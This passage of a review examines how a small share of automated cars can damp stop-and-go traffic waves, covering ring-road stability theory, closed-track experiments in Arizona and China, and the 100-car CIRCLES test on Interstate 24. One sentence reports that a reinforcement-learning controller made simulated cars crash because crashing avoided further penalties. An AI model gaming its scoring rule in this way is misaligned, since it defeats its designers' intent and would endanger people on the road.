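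On a fixed ring, one automated car can even raise everyone's speed. If it follows more closely than a person would, the human drivers have more room and go faster. Zheng and colleagues found that speed rose by over 6% when 5% of vehicles were automated. An open road has no fixed amount of space to share out in this way.

Traffic is also easier to keep stable on a short ring because a wave has to join up with itself, so only whole numbers of waves fit. Human drivers mostly amplify slow disturbances, which make long waves, and the longest ones don't fit on a short ring. Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, calculated which driver settings keep an all-human ring stable, for rings of three to 500 vehicles. The stable range shrank as they added vehicles and approached the stricter condition for a very long line. A small ring can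 thus be stable even though each of its drivers amplifies disturbances. They also found that damping every oscillation takes a larger share of automated cars than making sure that it eventually dies out.

In one experiment, a single automated car among about 21 removed a wave on a circular track, but this does not mean that a 5% share would be enough on a motorway.

*Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (Drummond and Zheng, 2020) identified a weakness in the theorem. If random disturbances act directly on the cars' speeds, they accumulate in the sum of the spacings, the one quantity the automated car cannot control, and the sum drifts at random whatever controller is used. This is mainly a problem with the model, since a real track has a fixed length. Drummond and Zheng note that practical disturbances, such as gusts of wind and small movements of the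 accelerator, act on acceleration, and the automated car can damp those.

### How small the minimum share can be

Since the ring theorem puts no limit on how the automated car behaves, it cannot show how many cars a real system would need. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, therefore put upper and lower limits on the controller's settings and searched within them for the smallest share that works. Taking logarithms turns the condition for a group of cars into one for a share:

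share × ln(automated gain) + (1 − share) × ln(human gain) ≤ 0

The automated gain is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and has to outweigh the positive logarithm of the human gain. Dividing the size of the automated logarithm by the human one gives the number of human drivers that one automated car can offset. This number varies with frequency, and its lowest value sets the critical share.

The model drivers are identical and only mildly unstable. They amplify disturbances with cycles longer than about 9 seconds. The effect is strongest for a cycle of about 14 seconds, when each driver enlarges the disturbance by 2.4%. With loose limits on the controller, one automated car could stabilise 184 of these drivers, a share of 0.54%. With tighter limits, the minimum share was 15.4%.

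The two figures come from very different controllers. Under the following rule from the previous section, the tighter limits produce an ordinary time gap of 1.5 seconds, while the loose limits produce one of 199 seconds. If traffic sped up by 1 km/h and stayed at the new speed, a car with the 199-second gap would eventually settle 55 metres further back. It passes on only about 1% of a 14-second disturbance because it barely responds to the vehicle ahead, and an error in its gap takes over three minutes to shrink by two-thirds. Bahavarnia and Taha note that wider limits on the settings lead to slower recovery. The 0.54% figure therefore has little practical value for a motorway, whereas the 15.4% figure comes from a controller much closer to one an engineer could build.

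Even the 15.4% figure is based on a very good automated car. The car's settings give 4.2 on the left side of the simple stability condition, more than twice the required 2. None of the 2018 ACC systems came near 4.2. The model also leaves out sensor delay.

The tighter case also shows why the condition has to hold at every frequency. For the 14-second cycle, which human drivers amplify most, one automated car offsets more than eight human drivers, so a share of about 11% would seem enough. For very slow disturbances, it offsets only five and a half, which raises the minimum share to 15.4%. Checking only the 14-second cycle would underestimate the required share by about a quarter.

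Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, lowered the estimate with a different test. They checked directly whether any wave pattern that fits on the ring would grow, whereas the older test required that no wave of any length could grow. With 24 identical human drivers and the tighter limits, four automated cars were enough instead of five, which lowered the share from 17.2% to 14.3%. The paper reports this drop of about three percentage points as a relative improvement of 17.14%.

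The saving would probably disappear on an open road, because the older test is too cautious only for a ring with a limited number of cars, where long waves do not fit. Bahavarnia and Taha had already noted in 2024 that the test is not over-cautious for a single-lane highway. The newer figure is useful for planning a track experiment, but the older one is the better guide for a motorway.

Using only the minimum number of automated cars also has drawbacks. In a case with 12 slightly varied human drivers, the new test allowed one automated car where the more cautious calculation required three. With one car, the vehicles strayed 28% further from their proper positions than with three. The stability radius, which is the smallest error in the model that would make the traffic unstable, fell by 92%. One car stabilises the traffic in the model, but a small mistake about how people drive would be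 enough to make it unstable again. Since nobody knows human gains precisely, anyone planning a real deployment would want more than the minimum.

### What each additional car contributes

A threshold does not show how the benefit grows as the share of automated cars rises. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models*, Alanqary, Bayen and colleagues (2025) calculated the best possible driving for one to five automated cars in a line of 20. The line followed a speed recording from Interstate 24 that was full of stop-and-go waves. The human drivers were simulated with a nonlinear model, so the calculation could also handle large disturbances. The automated cars had perfect knowledge of the traffic ahead and had to keep their gaps between 5 and 120 metres.

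| Automated cars among 20 | Reduction in total acceleration | Reduction in fuel use | Extra fuel saving, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 16.3% | 16.3 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 21.4% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 24.4% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 25.6% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 84.6% | 26.1% | 0.6 |

The first automated car saved more fuel than the next four put together. We would expect such diminishing returns because the gains multiply. If each automated car halves the disturbance that reaches it, the first removes half of the original disturbance, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

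Some of the pattern comes from the set-up, though. The first automated car drove directly behind the leader, where it could help all 19 others. Each later one joined further back, behind three more human drivers, and had fewer followers to help. A car at a random place in traffic would therefore help less on average than the first row of the table suggests. The computer search may also have missed better solutions for the cars at the back. Alanqary and colleagues observed that the fifth car was still far from a steady speed, even though its gap left room for improvement, so the last rows may understate what extra cars could achieve.

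The benefit also faded with distance. During the largest swing in the recording, the human drivers' strongest acceleration was about 1.5 times that of the automated car ahead of them. Without automation, their strongest braking was around three times the leader's. The automated car at the front delayed the growth of the wave but did not end it, as the open-road limit predicts for a long line.

In a second set of calculations, the automated cars minimised only their own acceleration. With one automated car, the line used 1.1% more fuel than under the full calculation. With five, it used 2% more, and total acceleration was 11.6% higher. At small shares, a car designed only to give its own passenger a smooth ride can therefore help the people behind almost as much as one designed to help them. Commercial ACC does not have this effect because it keeps a short gap and cannot foresee the traffic,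 whereas the cars in the calculation slowed early and opened large gaps before the car ahead braked.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that automated cars are evenly spaced, but real ones turn up more or less at random. At a share of one in 15, about one stretch in eight between automated cars would contain at least 30 human drivers. With a gain of 1.05 each, those drivers would more than quadruple a disturbance that started at the front of the stretch. Bunching is worse. Putting five automated cars in a row ahead of 70 human drivers gives the same overall product as spacing the five evenly among them, but a disturbance that starts just behind the five grows 30-fold before it reaches the next automated car. In the ring models of Bahavarnia and Taha, the arrangement does not affect whether small disturbances eventually die out, but it does affect how large they become first,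 which is what matters to a driver.

Large disturbances cause a different problem, because using a single gain assumes that a car's response grows in proportion to the slowdown ahead, which holds only near steady flow. To pass on a smaller slowdown than it receives, a car has to use up some of its gap. If the car ahead slows by 15 km/h for 20 seconds and the automated car slows by only half as much, the gap shrinks by about 42 metres. But at 50 km/h, a time gap of 1.5 seconds is only 21 metres, so the automated car will have to brake harder and can't keep its gain at 0.5. A controller can therefore have a low gain for brief or gentle disturbances but not for a full stop-and-go wave. In metastable traffic, which jams only after a large disturbance, a share of automated cars that passes the small-disturbance test may be too low.

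All these studies also assume a single lane. On a wider road, each lane needs an adequate share. If one car in 15 is automated but all of them keep to one of three equally busy lanes, that lane has a share of 20% and the other two have none. Cars changing lanes also move into the gaps that the automated cars need to smooth traffic. Molnár and colleagues suggest that drivers have less reason to overtake a car programmed to take their interests into account, but they leave the dynamics between lanes to future work.

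The formula still works fairly well when drivers differ, because it depends on the product of their gains. A line in which half the drivers have a gain of 1.00 and half have 1.10 behaves much like one in which every driver has 1.05. But drivers also differ in which frequencies they amplify. When Bahavarnia and Taha randomly varied the settings of their 24 drivers by up to 15%, the minimum number of automated cars rose from four to five.

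A harder problem is that drivers also create disturbances, as the uneven gaps in the Hefei experiment suggest, and the formula only accounts for the ones they pass on. Suppose each driver adds an independent random variation in speed of 1 km/h and has a gain of 1.05. Behind a perfectly steady automated car, the variation would reach about 5 km/h by the fourteenth driver and about 36 km/h by the fiftieth. Since the automated car is already perfectly steady, the only remedy in this calculation is to have another one before the variation grows that large.

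## Testing a small share on a closed track

According to the ring theorem, one automated car can smooth the flow of any number of human-driven cars if it knows the position and speed of every car and reacts instantly, but a real car can do neither. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2018) tested what one real car could do with a gap sensor and a simple rule.

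The three experiments used a flat, single-lane circular track 260 metres around, with 21 cars in two of them and 22 in the other. The setup repeated Sugiyama's, with 30 metres added to the track to fit longer American cars. The density of 0.081 to 0.085 cars per metre was close to the level at which jams began in the Nagoya stadium. Software could set the speed of one car, the University of Arizona's CAT Vehicle, while a person steered it. University employees drove the others. A camera at the centre tracked every car, and a logger in each car recorded its fuel use.

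Every run began with all the cars under human control. The researchers waited for a wave to form, let it persist for at least 45 seconds and then switched the controller on. They had asked the drivers to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth out the wave by hanging back. The drivers knew that the CAT Vehicle would switch between human and software control, but the researchers asked them to concentrate on their own driving instead of guessing which was active.

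### Two rules for one car

Both controllers are based on holding a car at the average speed of the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, drivers drive fast up to the queue, stop, and accelerate away again. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time without stopping. The gap in front of it grows while the car ahead drives faster and shrinks while that car waits in the queue.

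The controller called FollowerStopper holds a set speed, U, whenever that is safe. Its commanded speed depends on the gap and on v, which is the speed of the car ahead or U, whichever is lower:

| Gap to the car ahead | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| More than x₃ | U |
| Between x₂ and x₃ | v + (U − v) × (gap − x₂) / (x₃ − x₂) |
| Between x₁ and x₂ | v × (gap − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁) |
| Less than x₁ | 0 |

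The limits x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when the car is not catching up with the one ahead. They increase when the car is catching up, to leave room for braking, and are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres at a closing speed of 3 metres per second (m/s). Suppose the car is travelling at its set speed of 7.5 m/s, 12 metres behind a car travelling at 4.5 m/s. The gap is 43% of the way from x₂ to x₃, so the commanded speed is 43% of the way from 4.5 to 7.5 m/s, or about 5.8 m/s.

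While the gap is longer than x₃, the car does not respond to the car ahead, so its gain is zero. The ACC rule in the earlier sections never has this property, because it responds to every change in gap or speed. FollowerStopper cannot keep its gain at zero forever, since a long enough slowdown ahead will shrink the gap below x₃. Someone also has to choose U, which the researchers did in the experiment by watching the traffic.

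The other controller, a "PI controller with saturation", works out a speed for itself. It takes U to be the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds, which is roughly one lap, and aims for

target speed = U + 1 m/s × (gap − 7 m) / 23 m

where the fraction cannot go below 0 or above 1. With an average of 6 m/s and a gap of 18.5 metres, the target is 6.5 m/s, so the car gradually closes a long gap. When the gap is comfortable, each new command is halfway between the target and the previous command. When the gap is very short, the car copies the speed of the car ahead.

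Averaging over one lap works on a ring because a lap covers all the traffic. On an open road, an average over the last 38 seconds reflects only traffic the car has already met. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that U would have to come from the traffic ahead, for example by radio.

### The wave fades, returns and fades again

Experiment A used FollowerStopper among 21 cars, and the researchers changed its set speed several times. In the table, speed variation is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds, and hard braking is the number of decelerations above a threshold the researchers based on braking during the wave.

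| Period in Experiment A | Speed variation (m/s) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 8.58 | 24.1 | 1,827 |
| Set speed 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 18.1 | 1,780 |
| Set speed 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 14.9 | 1,915 |
| Set speed 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.5 | 2,085 |
| Set speed 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 17.2 | 1,952 |
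| Back to 7.5 m/s | 1.14 | 0.31 | 17.0 | 1,938 |
| Control off | 1.44 | 2.95 | 15.9 | 2,133 |

With the controlled car set to 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), speed variation was 81% lower than in the wave, fuel use was 40% lower and throughput was 14% higher. At 8 m/s, the car was set to go faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up and slowing down, and a wave formed again. The wave faded when the researchers lowered the setting, and came back when they returned the car to ordinary human driving.

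This sequence is the best evidence in the experiment. The drivers, cars and track stayed the same, and the traffic changed each time the rule did, so coincidence is unlikely.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The 40% fuel saving comes from the best 55 seconds of the run. When the researchers returned to the same setting, just after the new wave, fuel use averaged 17.0 litres. Across the whole controlled period it averaged about 16.5 litres, a saving of just under a third. The fuel data also changed between versions of the paper. The preprint (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reported a fall from 24.6 to 14.13 litres, though its speed and braking figures matched those in the published version.

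The throughput gain is even harder to interpret, because throughput was highest after control ended. The controller had left the traffic smooth, and a new wave takes time to grow. But drivers may also have become quicker with practice, in which case the controller did not cause all of the earlier 14% gain.

### A person can do it too

In Experiment B, a trained driver, not software, carried out FollowerStopper's rule. The driver first followed the car ahead like everyone else. Once a wave had formed, the driver held 14 mph (6.26 m/s), and later 16 mph (7.15 m/s), slowing only when safety required it. An observer calculated the speed to hold from the average speed over the previous lap.

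Experiment C used the averaging controller among 22 cars.

| Period | Speed variation (m/s) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: wave, ordinary driving | 2.36 | 9.50 | 21.8 | 1,828 |
| B: person holding 6.26 m/s | 1.58 | 4.22 | 17.8 | 1,822 |
| B: person holding 7.15 m/s | 1.19 | 2.27 | 17.1 | 2,008 |
| B: ordinary driving again | 2.25 | 9.43 | 20.6 | 1,908 |
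| C: before the strong wave | 1.62 | 1.11 | 18.9 | 2,160 |
| C: wave, no control | 3.85 | 9.66 | 26.3 | 1,755 |
| C: averaging controller | 1.74 | 2.47 | 20.7 | 1,711 |

The trained driver halved the speed variation and cut hard braking by 76% and fuel use by 21%. When the driver went back to closing gaps, hard braking returned almost to its original level. So the driving rule damped the wave, and it does not need automation.

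Other runs on the same ring used the same idea. Wu, Stern and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking vehicle trajectories and fuel rates in phantom traffic jams*, published data from eight experiments. In three of them, the CAT Vehicle's driver was simply told to hold a constant speed, as Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations*, describe. (This is a different Zheng from the author of the ring theorem.)

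Software may still damp the wave better than a person. FollowerStopper at 7.0 m/s cut speed variation to 0.67 m/s, while the person at 7.15 m/s cut it only to 1.19 m/s, even though the person's run, Experiment B, started with a weaker wave. With one run of each, this is only a hint. A more practical advantage is that software keeps to the rule. Stern and colleagues suggest that variable speed limits could work about as well if enough drivers obeyed them, but drivers often don't.

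A forecaster should therefore count the cars that follow a wave-damping rule, whether a person or a machine is driving. This count can differ from the number of automated cars, because cars with ordinary ACC might not follow such a rule and some human drivers could.

The averaging controller gave more modest results. It cut speed variation by 55% and fuel use by 21%, but throughput fell by 2.5%. A second wave formed while it was running, and the controller damped that one too. Before the strong wave, throughput for the same 22 cars was 2,160 vehicles an hour without a controller. Under control it was 1,711, so the controller made the jam less severe but did not restore the earlier flow.

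Giammarino and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this controller and found that its gain exceeds 1 at some frequency, whatever its settings. A car can therefore fail the string-stability test and still calm traffic on a ring road.

### Six automated cars in a line

*Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the Arizona result. On a straight test track of about 1.5 km in China, the researchers spread six automated cars through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 cars. Automated cars made up 100%, 67%, 50% and 32% of the followers. The leader held 20 or 30 km/h on cruise control. The researchers also repeated the tests of the three longer lines with people driving all the followers.

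The automated cars used the same kind of rule as the ACC systems in the section on measuring one vehicle, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and both response settings, k₁ and k₂, at 0.3. The table shows the length of the line and how much its average speed varied over time.

| Cars in line, leader's speed | Variation, all human (km/h) | Variation, six automated (km/h) | Length, all human (m) | Length, six automated (m) |
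|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cars, 20 km/h | 1.62 | 0.42 | 102 | 133 |
| 10 cars, 30 km/h | 1.80 | 0.56 | 129 | 164 |
| 13 cars, 20 km/h | 1.09 | 1.04 | 136 | 171 |
| 13 cars, 30 km/h | 1.49 | 1.12 | 162 | 209 |
| 20 cars, 20 km/h | 1.12 | 1.10 | 227 | 261 |
| 20 cars, 30 km/h | 2.31 | 1.12 | 276 | 330 |

In the 7-car line, where every follower was automated, speed variation grew only slightly from front to back. In the 10-car line, it grew much more slowly with automation than without. In the 13-car and 20-car lines, Zheng and colleagues found that automation had no significant effect on that growth.

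The results in the table are slightly more favorable to automation than that conclusion. In the 20-car line at 30 km/h, the average speed varied only half as much with the automated cars as without them. But there were only two or three runs at each setting, so one unusual run could have produced that difference or hidden a real effect elsewhere. At 20 km/h, the all-human line of 13 cars was steadier than the all-human line of 10, which left less for the automated cars to improve.

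The loss in throughput was more consistent. The automated cars left longer gaps than drivers who had been told to follow closely, so every mixed line was longer than its all-human equivalent and carried fewer vehicles an hour at the same speed. The lengths in the table imply a loss of 13 to 23%. At 20 km/h, the line of 20 lost 13% of its throughput with almost no gain in steadiness.

This trade-off came from the settings and is not inevitable. In the team's simulations of the 20-car line, raising k₂ (the response to the speed of the car ahead) from 0.3 to 1 made the line steadier and slightly shorter. Lowering it to 0.2 made the fifteenth car hit the fourteenth as the line set off.

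### Why 5% was enough in one test and 32% was not in the other

The leader of the Chinese line did the job of Stern's controlled car, holding a constant speed as FollowerStopper does when it has room. Even the all-human lines therefore had one steady car in 20, a share of 5%. Stern and colleagues measured the effect of introducing a steady car into traffic that had none, while the Chinese experiment measured what six ordinary followers add to traffic that already has one.

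Zheng and colleagues' earlier comparison of the Arizona ring with the Hefei platoon supports this reading. They treated the ring as a line with the controlled car at its head, like the platoon, which had a steady leader on a straight road. Speed variation grew from car to car in much the same way in both. In Experiments A and B, speed variation rose from about 0.4 m/s at the front to between 1.4 and 2.0 m/s at the back. The controlled car had not changed how the people behind it drove. A new disturbance started to grow straight away, but it passed through only about 20 cars before it reached the controlled car again.

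The six automated followers could not interrupt that growth in the same way, because their rule made them respond to every change ahead. With their settings, the left side of the simple stability condition is 1.575, but it needs to be at least 2. With no delay, their gain peaks at about 1.02. The team also measured the cars' lag in carrying out commands, and a typical lag of half a second raises the peak to about 1.07. Cars like these cannot absorb a wave, but they can avoid adding the small, random changes of speed that human drivers make, which helps most when few human drivers are left in the line.

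The source of the disturbance also differed. In Arizona, the controlled car had a large wave to remove when control began. In China, the leader introduced no disturbance, so all the variation came from the followers. An automated car near the front had little to damp and could do nothing about disturbances that started behind it.

Finally, the ring tests whether a disturbance eventually dies out, while the line tests whether it grows from car to car. For a controller they designed, Giammarino and colleagues calculated that one car in 22 (about 5%) was enough to make disturbances die out eventually, but that one in four (25%) was needed to stop them from growing on the way.

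### What a track test can establish

A track lets researchers switch one car's driving rule on and off while everything else stays the same, which is very hard to do on a motorway. The Arizona experiments show that one car's driving can remove a wave that 20 other drivers would otherwise keep going. They are much weaker evidence for how large the benefit would be or what share of automated cars a real road would need.

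The researchers tested each of the three versions of the rule in a single run of less than ten minutes, and they picked the best period of control for their headline results. This is too little data to estimate how much the results would vary with other drivers or on another day.

The instructions to drivers probably also increased the benefit. At around 20 to 25 km/h, acceleration varied roughly twice as much on the Arizona ring as in Hefei, where drivers were told to drive normally. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction to close gaps in Arizona. Harder acceleration burns more fuel, so a steady car can save more fuel among such drivers than in ordinary traffic.

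The tight bend seems to matter less. In the same paper, a steady leader and 11 followers drove at 20 km/h, first on a straight track and then on a circle about as large as the one in Arizona. The last car's speed varied by 1.29 m/s on the straight and 1.07 m/s on the circle. The researchers used a strict 1% significance threshold and concluded that the straight and the circle were equivalent. At the more usual 5% threshold, they would have found a small difference.

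The ring had a single lane, so no other driver could move into the gap that the controlled car has to open to absorb a wave. Nobody could overtake either, so the controlled car's set speed limited everyone's average speed. On a motorway, impatient drivers would go round it. Stern and colleagues call their work a precursor to larger experiments on real freeways, and say that a share of around 5% assumes automated cars are spaced evenly along the road and exchange information about the traffic ahead.

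On a closed track, the controlled car also drives back into traffic it has already affected. The wave in Experiment A moved backwards at about 9.2 m/s while the cars moved forwards at a little over 6 m/s, so each car met it about every 17 seconds. At that rate, the controlled car would have met the wave about ten times before the researchers chose the 7.5 m/s setting, compared with once on an open road.

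## Testing a small share on an open highway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville, Tennessee. The consortium included several of the researchers behind the Arizona ring experiments. They wanted to know whether a few steady cars could also calm traffic on a real road, where new waves keep arriving from ahead and drivers can change lanes. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the three years of planning for the test, then the largest experiment of its kind. The team named it the MegaVanderTest and planned to measure energy use, variation in speed and how often drivers braked.

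The road suited the test because it has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning and 276 cameras on 40 poles cover 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of it. Software uses the video to trace the paths of vehicles in every lane, so the researchers could measure both the automated cars and the traffic around them.

### Getting enough cars onto the road

A hundred cars make up a small share of the traffic on a highway that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. To raise that share, the drivers went in loops, driving west towards Nashville, leaving at an exit and returning east. The first plan was a single loop of about 34 minutes, which would have sent about 176 automated cars an hour through the traffic lights at each end. At one of those lights, only 355 vehicles an hour normally turned left, and the planners expected the extra cars to create a long queue. They therefore used two overlapping loops. About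 two-thirds of the drivers took one loop, in lane 2 or 3, and the rest took the other, in lane 4, so nobody used lane 1, on the far left.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, put the expected share at 1 to 3%, or one automated car among 30 to 100 human drivers. A rough check gives 2.4%, based on 176 automated cars an hour in four lanes that each carry 1,800 vehicles an hour. In calculations by Bahavarnia and Taha and by Molnár and colleagues, realistic controllers needed a share of 15 to 25% to stop waves from growing. The automated cars were therefore unlikely to eliminate the waves on I-24, and the team could reasonably hope only for a stretch of calmer traffic behind each one.

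### Advice from a server, control in the car

A central program called the speed planner ran on a server and calculated target speeds along the road. A controller in each car then set the car's speed using the target and readings from the car's own sensors. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the planner as a way to give the cars information about traffic too far ahead for their sensors to detect.

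That information reached the planner about three minutes late. It came from INRIX, a traffic-data company, as average speeds across all lanes for stretches of road about half a mile (800 metres) long. A wave moving backwards at 16 km/h travels that far in three minutes. The planner therefore had to estimate the waves' current positions, with help from the speeds that the automated cars reported every second.

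The software could do different things in each of the fleet's three makes of car. In the Toyotas, it could request a particular acceleration. In the Cadillacs and Nissans, which made up most of the fleet, it could only change the settings of the car's own ACC, as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel.

The Nissans used a controller produced by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that simulated cars crashed under the first scoring rule because crashing avoided further penalties. The next version still scored only the automated car's own energy use, and most of the resulting controllers made fuel economy worse. The traffic as a whole saved no fuel even when the automated car did. Results improved when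 the team scored the automated car together with the 24 human drivers behind it and made the software plan further ahead.

In simulations by Alanqary and colleagues, cars that minimised only their own acceleration also helped the drivers behind them, but those cars had perfect information about the traffic ahead.

The final controller chose the ACC's speed setting and one of three time gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. The speed setting caps the car's speed, much like the set speed in FollowerStopper, but the software could not set it below 20 mph (32 km/h). In slower traffic the cap had no effect, and the car followed the one ahead under its ordinary ACC.

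The week did not go smoothly:

| Day in November 2022 | Main fleet | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | Over 80 Nissans on ordinary ACC | Several faults in five cars trying the learned controller |
| Tuesday 15 | None | Bad weather |
| Wednesday 16 | Over 80 Nissans on the learned controller | Planner offline for about ten minutes; some cars' direction of travel misread |
| Thursday 17 | Over 80 Nissans on the learned controller | Planner slow to respond, or not responding at all |
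| Friday 18 | 100 Nissans on the learned controller | None |

Only on Friday did the main fleet run the learned controller without a reported fault.

### One car and one wave

The most detailed result comes from a single Toyota RAV4, which Hayat and colleagues ran in lane 3 on the Wednesday, between 8:10 and 8:50 am. Its controller used a set of equations, without machine learning, to calculate three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The second moved the car towards a target speed, which came from the planner or, if that was unavailable, from the average speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave. The third slowed the car as gently as the gap allowed whenever the car ahead slowed.

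The cars in front of the Toyota slowed and sped up repeatedly as a wave moved back through the lane. For part of the wave, the Toyota and the cars behind it held a steady speed. The Toyota then caught up with the slowest traffic and had to slow down too. The variance of speed (the average squared difference from the mean) was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota and 9.4 m²/s² over the 400 metres behind it, which is 52% lower.

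Variance uses squared differences, so it makes the change look larger than it would feel to a driver. The standard deviation was about 16 km/h ahead and 11 km/h behind, a drop of 31%. The 81% drop on the Arizona ring was also in standard deviation, and is equivalent to a 96% drop in variance.

In their introduction, Hayat and colleagues describe the result as 50% less variance "over 1.4 km behind the AV". Their own detailed figures contradict this:

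| Distance behind the Toyota | Change from the 1,400 m ahead | Change from the 200 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

The 1.4 km is the length of road ahead of the car. Variance was slightly higher over the 1.4 km behind the car than over the 1.4 km ahead of it. The paper's conclusion, a reduction of around 50% up to 600 metres behind the car, is closer to the figures.

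Oscillations returned at about that distance, much as they grew back behind the steady cars in the track tests. At the ring's spacing of about 12 metres per car, 600 metres would hold just under 50 cars, and fewer in faster traffic. If the automated cars were evenly spaced, with 30 to 100 human drivers for each, they could calm between about half and all of the traffic. The real share must have been lower, because lane 1 had no automated cars and those in the other lanes were unevenly spaced.

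It is hard to tell how much of the 52% the Toyota caused. Speeds ahead of and behind any car differ somewhat, because waves grow, fade and merge. This wave also happened to be roughest just in front of the Toyota, where the figures imply a variance of about 31 over the nearest 200 metres, compared with 19.6 over the full 1,400. An ordinary car in the same place might also have had calmer traffic behind it than in front.

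Hayat and colleagues also looked at lane 1, where the wave continued through the same stretch of road, but they compared the lanes only by eye. The rest of the traffic was also partly automated, since over 80 Nissans were running the learned controller that morning. The result covers only one wave in one run.

The existing recordings would allow a much better test. A researcher could pick thousands of ordinary cars in similar waves, compare the traffic ahead of and behind each one in the same way, and count how often the variance falls by half. The Toyota's result would be strong evidence if this happened with one ordinary car in a thousand, but would mean little if it happened with one in three.

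Even without that test, a steady car very likely affects the drivers closest behind it, because a driver stuck behind it in the same lane cannot keep speeding up and stopping as the cars ahead of it do. How large the effect is and how far it reaches are much less certain.

### Evidence from the whole fleet

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what the traffic would have done without the fleet of automated cars, and that traffic varies too much from day to day to compare days. Instead, they took recordings from 7 to 9 am on Wednesday to Friday and grouped vehicles by how far they were behind the nearest working automated car.

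Vehicles close behind an automated car had less varied speeds and used less fuel per second than those further back. On the Friday, Jang and colleagues also measured the combined spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic, using the determinant of a variance matrix. It was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres of an automated car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The determinant is proportional to the square of the area that the data cover on a graph of speed against acceleration, so that area was about 16% smaller close behind the automated cars.

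Jang and colleagues estimated fuel use from each vehicle's recorded motion. The fuel result is harder to interpret because average speed was also lower close behind the automated cars. A slower car usually burns less fuel each second but takes longer to cover each kilometre, so it may use just as much over the whole trip. Fuel per kilometre would have been a better measure.

Comparing vehicles by their distance from an automated car is also a poor substitute for choosing at random which vehicles to treat. Vehicles, including the automated ones, are closer together in a jam, so a vehicle 100 metres behind an automated car is more likely to be in slow traffic than one a kilometre behind, even if the automated cars have no effect. The comparison could also understate the effect. If the fleet calmed the whole road, the distant vehicles used for comparison benefited too.

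Jang and colleagues also compared days, despite their own warning. Speeds varied less on Friday, with the learned controller, than on Monday, with ordinary ACC, or on Tuesday, with no automated fleet. But each condition was tested on only one day, and the weather on Tuesday was bad.

The precise fuel savings in the 2024 paper come from simulation. When 4% of the cars in a single lane were automated and the lead car replayed real speeds from I-24, fuel economy improved by 9.1% in miles per gallon, which means the cars used 8.3% less fuel. In a scenario with a strong wave, the part of the controller designed for low speeds improved fuel economy by 23%. The 4% share was higher than the 1 to 3% expected on the road, and cars could not change lanes because there was only one.

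*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), in its review of earlier work, lists a higher saving of 12 to 16% for the learned controller in the field test itself. It cites the journal version of the study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025). The results section of the 2024 version contains no such figure. Because the test had no untreated comparison, 12 to 16% is unlikely to be the saving for all the traffic on I-24. It may instead compare vehicles close behind automated cars with vehicles further back. The same list gives 15% for the Arizona ring, where the best result was 40%, so its figures need checking against the original studies before anyone uses them in a forecast.

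Two companion papers appeared in the same journal in February 2025, but neither abstract reports an effect on traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the control system, and *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test for the CIRCLES* describes the planning and the lessons learned. In 2024, Ameli and colleagues wrote only that preliminary analyses "suggest a measurable impact on highway traffic". Four years after the test, no clear effect of the 100 cars on the whole traffic stream appears to have been published.

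### The most that smoother driving could save

Ji and colleagues calculated how much fuel the waves on I-24 waste when no automated fleet is present. They used recordings from the same cameras of weekday mornings over nine weeks, between 17 May and 19 July 2024. After they excluded holidays and some badly disrupted days, 40 days remained.

The researchers reconstructed over 500,000 journeys from average speeds instead of following individual vehicles. They averaged the recorded speeds over every 32 metres of road and 4 seconds of time, then used these averages to calculate the path of an imaginary car starting every 4 seconds. The averaging removes some of the unevenness of individual driving.

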